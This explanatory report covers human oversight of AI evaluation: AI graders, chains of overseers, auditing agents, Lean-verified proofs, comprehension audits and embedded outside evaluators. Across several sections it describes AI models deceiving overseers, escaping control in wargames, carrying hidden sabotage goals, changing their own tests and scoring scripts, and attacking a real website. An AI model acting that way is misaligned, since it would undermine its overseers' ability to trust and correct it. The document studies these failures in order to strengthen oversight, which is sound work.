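Debate makes a single difficult judgement easier, but a person would still have to read a million debates to judge a million transcripts. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the difficulty of judging it does. One response is to let AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and give people the rest.

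In their fact-checking task, Jain and colleagues had people judge the sentences on which the AI grader was least confident. They ran the grader 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. People judged the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%, so the combined system reached 89.3% accuracy overall, better than the AI or people alone.

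They then gave people different kinds of AI help with the difficult sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the verdict was right but made people less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and relevant quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not lower it on the others. With this kind of help and a majority vote, the combined system was 91.3% accurate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that a persuasive explanation could lead people to defer to the AI every time, which would defeat the purpose of asking them.

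As the participants gained experience, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than having no help. A team would therefore have to keep testing whether AI assistance still helps its evaluators.

The larger weakness is that people never see the cases where the AI is confidently wrong. Based on the published figures, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the sentences sent to people, and the other 125 or so, more than half, were among the sentences the AI was sure about.

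A grader's stated confidence is also a poor guide until someone has tested it. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), taking GPT-4's confidence at face value never reached the target of 85% agreement with people on two of four datasets. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that confidence predicts agreement with people less reliably when a grader has more answers to choose from.

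Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set the cut-off using cases whose correct verdicts are known. They find how uncertain the grader can be before too many of its verdicts are wrong. To allow for luck, they use the upper end of a confidence interval rather than the observed error rate. If 15 of 300 accepted verdicts were wrong, the observed rate would be 5%, but the one-sided 95% upper limit would be about 7.6%, so a team that wanted at most 5% would have to accept fewer verdicts. In their system, an uncertain grader searches the web and tries again. If it is still uncertain, it leaves the case for a person.

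This guarantee requires new cases to resemble the labelled ones, which may not be true of a new model's transcripts. It also limits the share of accepted verdicts that are incorrect, which is the wrong target when failures are rare. If 2% of transcripts contain a failure, a grader that passes everything is wrong only 2% of the time, so it would satisfy a 5% limit without catching any failures.

### Chains of overseers

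If people can't judge the strongest models directly, they could start with a weaker model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. Once judged trustworthy, that model would oversee the next. People would still decide whether to trust the first model and how large each step should be.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work. They had models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping control. They rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

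chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers then measured how skill at each game rises with general ability, as rated on a public leaderboard. This let them estimate an overseer's chances against an opponent of any general ability.

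A chain works only if every step succeeds, so five steps with a 90% chance each have a 59% chance overall. The chain is still better than a single large step if that step would have a lower chance of success. The best number of steps depends on the game. The table shows the estimates for the best chain when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
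|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The estimates fall further as the gap widens.

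These figures are not forecasts for real systems. The opponents were prompted to deceive, another model decided who had won the wargames, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent. The chain could do worse if one overseer passes a flaw on to the next. People might do better than the AI overseers in some of these games, since Engels and colleagues acknowledge that many of the planted faults would be obvious to a person. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a chain will work just because each model is only slightly stronger than its overseer.

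### Auditing agents

Automated audits give AI more of the work than the other methods do, because the AI chooses what to look for as well as judging what it finds. Researchers test how well an auditing agent does this by planting a flaw in a model and seeing whether the agent finds it.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents that Anthropic tested in 2025. The first investigated a model with a hidden goal, a task that Anthropic had earlier given to four human teams. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, partly because it tended to fixate on an early theory. Running many copies and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The second built tests for a behaviour that researchers had described, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with that behaviour from one without it. The third looked for any worrying behaviour and found 7 of 10 planted ones,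 but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it had learned not to admit to. The auditing agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. With only an ordinary chat interface, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. Adding the best tool, which used a second model to write many fragments of text for the target to complete outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58%. Most of this improvement disappeared on the models that the researchers had made hardest to audit.

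Some tools produced useful evidence that did not help the agent. It sometimes neglected the tools, mistook noise for a clue or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A person can help here. In the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a human reader found two saboteurs that the automated report had missed. But the person and the agent together still missed some evidence. One saboteur, when given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic, but nobody tried this prompt during the audit.

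Planted flaws also make the task easier because the auditor knows there is a flaw to find. An agent told to make ten guesses will make ten even if the model is harmless. In a real pre-release audit, a person has to decide whether any of the suspected flaws are real and serious enough to delay the release.

### Proofs that nobody has to read

The clearest case of people trusting AI's work without understanding it comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It has 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Reading it at one line a second would take more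 than two years of full-time work. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People can rely on this because a proof in Lean is checked by the kernel, a small program that verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks. If the kernel is sound, a deceptive model could not get a false theorem accepted, even by writing a million misleading lines.

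Lean's kernel doesn't check everything. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, explains that a file can add its own axioms or contain a placeholder that accepts an unproved step. A routine command exposes extra axioms, but it is harder to catch a formal statement that doesn't mean what mathematicians intended. The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to read that statement to check its meaning.

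The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a function called zeta equals zero. The familiar infinite sum for zeta works only in a region where the function is never zero. A formal statement limited to that region would be easy to prove and would leave the real question unanswered, but the kernel would still certify it. The correct statement is short, and people had written it in Lean more than a year before Alpöge released the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts could therefore judge the statement without understanding the proof.

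Mathematicians still want to understand proofs, because a certificate doesn't show why a theorem is true or what else the method might solve. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. Its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

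Most safety evaluations have no equivalent of the formal statement. To prove that a model will not meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon, somebody would first have to define meaningful help. The definition would depend on what the person already knew, what equipment they had and how the model's advice worked out in a laboratory. Evaluators also discover new kinds of failure as they read transcripts, so they can't write the full definition in advance.

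Engineers can specify some parts of a safety case precisely, such as a rule that no data may leave a sandbox. But even an exact test can encode the wrong requirement, as SWE-bench Verified did when it rejected correct fixes. A proof covers every case its statement describes, including those an evaluation would miss because nobody thought to test them.

### Who checks the checker

Without a kernel, an AI grader needs checking, and any AI model that checks it needs checking too. The methods above end this regress at different points. Badshah and colleagues end it with a set of labelled cases, debate ends it with the judge, and a chain of overseers ends it with the first model that people decide to trust.

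Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes the better grader overall, because people may still notice things that AI misses, and a model capable of scheming might sabotage its ratings. They also argue that, however capable AI becomes, someone has to keep asking people what they want, because an AI's behaviour is aligned with human values only if people would endorse it, and those values change.

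Even if a sufficiently capable AI could predict what a human committee would decide, the committee would still have to meet at least occasionally to check whether the predictions were right, particularly in new situations where earlier decisions are a poor guide. The AI's ability to predict decisions would be a good reason to convene the committee less often, and relying on the predictions might even be safer, because a model can manipulate real people.

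Others hope a well-designed procedure can end the regress. If the rules of a debate made honesty the winning strategy, the judge would not need to be as capable as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this idea, but they had to adjust the rules to stop the critic from exploiting the judge. They could confirm that the judge remained accurate only because the mathematics problems had known answers.

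AI is also beginning to develop oversight methods. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes an experiment in which Claude looked for ways to use weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In later work, Claude worked by itself to train models to score better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception. If a benchmark doesn't test for one kind of deception, scores can improve while that deception continues, and someone outside the process has to notice it.

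Leaving the final judgment to a person doesn't guarantee a right answer, since the average participant in the fact-checking study was wrong a quarter of the time. It works best when AI can reduce a large question to one that a person can answer reliably, such as whether a quotation supports a sentence or whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Nobody has shown how to do this for questions such as whether a new plan for a biological weapon would work.

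## Arrangements that keep human oversight effective

Even with AI assistance, a human reviewer still has to make a judgement, and needs the knowledge, time and evidence to make it well. An organisation can rely on each reviewer to secure these, or it can build them into its routines. Most of the routines that researchers have proposed cost little compared with training a model, but few have been properly tested.

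### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits in October 2026 to stop teams from approving work that none of their members understands. Auditors pick a "contribution", a piece of research or engineering that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new training method. It may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. As in a thesis defence, the people who directed the work and accepted its results have to explain it, however much of it AI did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the people explaining the work would include the engineers who had the model debug its own tests.

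The auditors, ideally outsiders with deep access to the company, first study the code, the experiment's design and the decision records without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice, which might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must question and grade the team from their own understanding.

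Teams need a deep understanding of their contribution's design, how the software behaves, and the process they followed, including why they made important changes. Good familiarity is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results. They need only a limited understanding of a model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry understands these well. If a model had repaired a scoring script, someone on the team would have to explain what the script does with a run that times out, but not why the tested model misbehaves more at low effort. One person doesn't have to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer questions about each important point.

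A team passes if its answers are adequate throughout, even with small gaps. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if the weakness is in a less critical part or arose because an expert recently left. It fails if it has even one critical gap or a pattern of poor answers about something central. The company then has to pause every release that depends on the contribution, including those for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and have to roll back the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

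Auditors would choose some contributions because they are important or show signs of hasty review, and others at random. If a share f of contributions would fail, and the auditors examine n at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n

The chance that all n audits pass is (1 − f)^n, where f is the failure rate. If f is 10%, 22 audits would all pass about 10% of the time, so they have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

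| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These numbers are enough to detect widespread ignorance, which is what Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, but not rare gaps. Even 22 straight passes would rule out only failure rates above about 13%, with 95% confidence. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 22 audits have a 68% chance of finding a failure when the true failure rate is 10%.

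A pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors for about three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the developer's staff time, excluding onboarding and arranging access. That is about seven staff hours per audit, which a frontier developer could easily spare. The 45 auditor hours per audit are harder to find because auditors need specialist knowledge of the field, and few organisations outside the developers have people with it.

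Nobody has reported a pilot of these audits. The proposal's two worked examples are fictional cases that Claude Fable drafted and the researchers edited. In one, a team answers questions about the architecture well but fails on a follow-up question. The evidence that the audits would prevent errors is therefore indirect. For instance, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2014 study of ordinary software in which participation in code review predicted the number of defects found after release.

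The proposed pilot would be non-binding and would check, among other things, whether auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time. Agreement matters because a company will not stop a release over a grade that depends on who gave it. But two auditors could agree and both be wrong. A better test would be whether teams that do badly in audits later turn out to have more serious defects in their work. Developers could check this by adopting a proposal from Chan and others, which Bodkin and colleagues also describe, to go back over known defects and record how long each took to find and how much review it had received.

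Staff might cram for the examination. A team told on Monday about a Thursday meeting could spend three days having a model explain the code. Short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and a search of the records for signs of earlier understanding should expose a shallow rehearsal. They may not expose a team that has used a good AI tutor to learn a small contribution thoroughly. Cramming would still leave the team better prepared for the next fault, but it can't repair a decision that the team made without understanding.

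Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. Managers who want to release on time can put pressure on internal auditors, and outside auditors may depend on the developer for income or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues propose rules against conflicts of interest and a review board to watch for slipping standards. Their strongest remedy is to make audits compulsory and stop developers from choosing their auditors. Only that remedy deals with the threat of losing access, and it would probably need a law.

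Competitive pressure is harder to overcome. An audit that can halt a release hurts a company most when a rival is about to overtake it, which is also when staff are most likely to approve work they haven't read. Bodkin and colleagues reply that developers have their own reasons to keep understanding their systems, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let in outside evaluators. However, neither company's commitment includes testing what staff understand, and letting evaluators observe is a much smaller concession than letting them stop a launch. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a requirement on all competing developers would be the best protection. Without one, a company under pressure could lower the audit's pass mark.

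### Reading transcripts before seeing the AI's verdict

Comprehension audits would test how well people understand finished work. A team can test the AI graders by regularly reading a random sample of transcripts, including those the graders passed, since flagged transcripts can't show what a grader missed.

Software draws a sample of transcripts and hides the AI grader's verdicts. A person reads each transcript and records a judgement and a short reason before seeing the grader's verdict. Where the two disagree, a second person reads the transcript without knowing which judgement came from the AI. Recording the judgement first prevents anchoring, and the reasons may reveal a kind of failure missing from the rubric.

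Reading 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each takes one person about a month, which is affordable when running the tests is itself expensive. Evaluating several agents on a benchmark called ExploitBench cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits, according to *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues. But if the runs were long and each transcript took two hours to read, the same sample would take a year, so the team would have to read fewer transcripts or only parts of them.

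The readers need testing too. If 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a failure and readers recognise 70% of failures, they will find about 14, and the team will estimate a failure rate of 1.4% instead of 2%. Mixing in transcripts with known failures would give a rough estimate of the share that readers miss. If they caught 28 of 40, their true catch rate could be between about 55% and 82%.

A team could use the same planted failures to test whether hiding the grader's verdict helps. It would take failures that the grader had wrongly passed and show that verdict to half of the readers before they judged. If those readers caught 45% of the failures and the others caught 70%, anchoring would be making readers who saw the verdict miss an extra quarter of the failures that only a person could have caught. Chan and others have proposed a related exercise, oversight red-teaming, in which a developer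 directs an AI to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its oversight systems notice. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, the proposal emphasises automated systems, but a team could include its human readers.

There is reasonable evidence for each part of this procedure, though not for the whole. The UK AI Security Institute reads transcripts by hand for its published capability results. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, seeing an incorrect AI verdict made people less accurate. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic now advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty. None of this shows how carefully people would read after hundreds of transcripts, in the week before a release.

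### Practice, rotation and deliberate pauses

Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures to protect overseers' attention and skill. They say developers should build deliberate pauses into the software, along with displays that help people regain their sense of what an agent is doing. Organisations that use agents should rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue, and preserve their knowledge of the subject.

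The case for pauses draws on a psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. Routine decisions encourage the fast kind, and people do not easily switch in the middle of a task. A pause is supposed to force them to switch to the slow kind. For example, the software might make reviewers write down what a command will do before approving it.

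If this pause took 30 seconds, a reviewer with 200 requests a day would spend 100 minutes a day on it, and would probably soon be typing the same few words each time. Limiting the pause to the ten requests that would be hardest to undo would cut this to five minutes. But then somebody, or more likely another AI classifier, has to pick out those ten, and any dangerous request missed at that step goes through without a pause.

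Rotation gives tired people a rest and brings in others who haven't got used to a system's oddities, but it also takes experienced people away from the work. Bodkin and colleagues would allow a team about two months to regain its understanding of an important system after an expert leaves. If a new evaluator needed close to that long, a team that rotated people every quarter would be short of experience most of the time. Switching between reviewing and other work during the day would rest people's attention without this loss.

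Practicing without AI adds more working time as AI improves. If a team does one task in ten unaided, its total hours rise by 10% when those tasks take twice as long as they would with AI, and by 40% when they take five times as long. Managers will therefore be most tempted to cancel the practice when staff are doing the least work themselves. Reading transcripts before seeing the AI's verdict adds less time, because it keeps evaluators in practice while producing results the team needs anyway.

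Other industries test skill more formally. Nuclear operators, for instance, must pass licensing exams, but these cover engineered systems whose principles are well understood. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their recommendations on AI evaluators. A team that adopts them should measure whether its reviewers catch more planted failures afterwards, since feeling more alert is not good evidence of improvement.

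### Disclosing what the model did

Readers of a system card usually can't tell which results depend on work by the model being tested. Anthropic's admission about Opus 4.6 was useful because it gave readers a reason to be cautious, but it was too general for them to know which results to doubt. A developer could instead publish a record of each step. The table shows part of such a record for a hypothetical evaluation.

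| Step | Who did it | What a person checked |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs to the scoring script | The model under test, in 14 changes | An engineer read and tested all 14 |
| Grading of 12,500 transcripts | An older model | Two readers judged a random 1,000 without seeing its verdicts |
| Summary of the results | The model under test | Nobody compared it with the transcripts |

An outsider could see from this record that the summary deserves the most suspicion, though the scoring script might sound more worrying.

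Records also help when a fault is discovered later. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary in the security publication SC Media, describes a hypothetical evaluator who discovers after three months that a harness was set up wrongly. A customer would want to know whether its own tests had used that set-up. The commentary proposes a "receipt" for every evaluation, showing the version, the configuration, who approved it and what had changed.

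The case is realistic. Irregular, which supplied the environments in Anthropic's three incidents, also ran a test for OpenAI in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. The model attacked a real website because it had the same name as the fictional target. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same issue in one scenario. The commentary is about contracts for security testing and does not discuss which steps AI performed, but a receipt could easily list them.

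Most of this record would take little work to produce, because a harness can log versions and changes automatically. The last column takes more work, since somebody has to do the checking before the company can report it. There is no direct evidence that disclosure makes evaluations more accurate, and if the rule is vague, companies could give answers such as "AI assisted with the analysis". Disclosure is more useful if someone outside the company can verify the record and ask about any blanks.

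### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

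In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and so did Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. These commitments are all voluntary, and NPR reported that evaluators have no uniform rules to support them when dealing with much more powerful companies.

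In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published AEF-1, a voluntary checklist that outside evaluators can use to show that they worked with a basic level of independence, access and transparency. According to Bodkin and colleagues, AEF-1 covers access to the AI system, its data and its documentation, but does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 without finding out who had repaired the scoring script.

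The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out stricter terms. Evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. Developers should host several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and the access they had.

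Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the result. This makes it harder for the developer to rely on general assurances. But an evaluator who checks only agreed claims may miss a risk that nobody made a claim about, much as an AI grader misses failures that aren't in its rubric. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

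To carry out its pledge, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group, which appears to break the open letter's condition on commercial ties. Anthropic has since also given METR employee-level access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

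On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic, using CNA and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

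| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Limited to agreed claims, models and periods |
| Publication | No prior approval needed | Independent conclusions in two reports |
| Permitted redactions | Limited to areas such as customer data, privileged information and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |

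OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Apollo's terms support that criticism. METR's agreement looks better suited to finding unexpected misbehaviour. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run.

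### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 report on the speed of research at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can produce. METR began the work before the September pledges, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours, close to the estimate for a pilot of comprehension audits.

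METR could use benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. A recent system card had put the acceleration at 1.7 times the earlier rate. With the unreleased models, METR estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also learned that staff, in informal polls, thought the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. It treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

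The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered that figure substantially uncertain.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research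 group says*. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers could not have learned how close the company was to the threshold from the public report or from testing the released models.

METR also criticized Anthropic after getting access. In May, after seeing non-public material about an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from models that automate research was very low.

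METR acknowledged that, because of Anthropic's redactions, readers of the November report have to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason, particularly if faster development is the danger, but allowing such redactions also lets the company under review decide how much of the case against it people can see.

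METR had access to confidential material, but most readers received its conclusion with much of the supporting evidence removed, which illustrates the distinction in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Letting a second evaluator examine the same material and publish its own conclusion would help without revealing trade secrets. It would be especially valuable in this case because researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the data.

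Even with access, an evaluator can publish an opinion but can't make the company act on it. Thezvi reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on METR's report and Anthropic's scaling policy, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. GovAI's escalation proposal would at least settle in advance who has to respond.

### Outside evaluators and the developer's own models

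METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models in the form of tokens, the units of text by which developers charge. It uses these tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reported that during the Anthropic investigation, METR used tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse data. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Chen and colleagues point out that such tools need evaluation themselves.

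This dependence gives a developer some leverage, because the developer could withdraw free access that is worth a lot of money. Dependence can also lead an outside team to repeat the developer's mistakes. If both use the same model to read transcripts, they may overlook the same failures and then cite each other's results as confirmation.

How much this matters depends on the task. A person can read and rerun the code a model writes to fit a trend to benchmark scores, but checking a model's judgment of which of 70,000 messages look suspicious requires reading many of the messages it did not flag. There is no evidence that using Claude distorted METR's estimate, and most of that use was for data analysis. Switching to another company's model would reduce the developer's leverage but probably not remove many shared errors, since frontier models from different companies tend to make the same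 mistakes.

Independent funding for computing would address the leverage, and having people read a random sample would give some protection against the shared errors. Bodkin and colleagues also propose that the review board look for signs that auditors relied too much on AI. In an investigation like METR's, someone on the team would have to be able to explain, without a model's help, how the data led to each conclusion.
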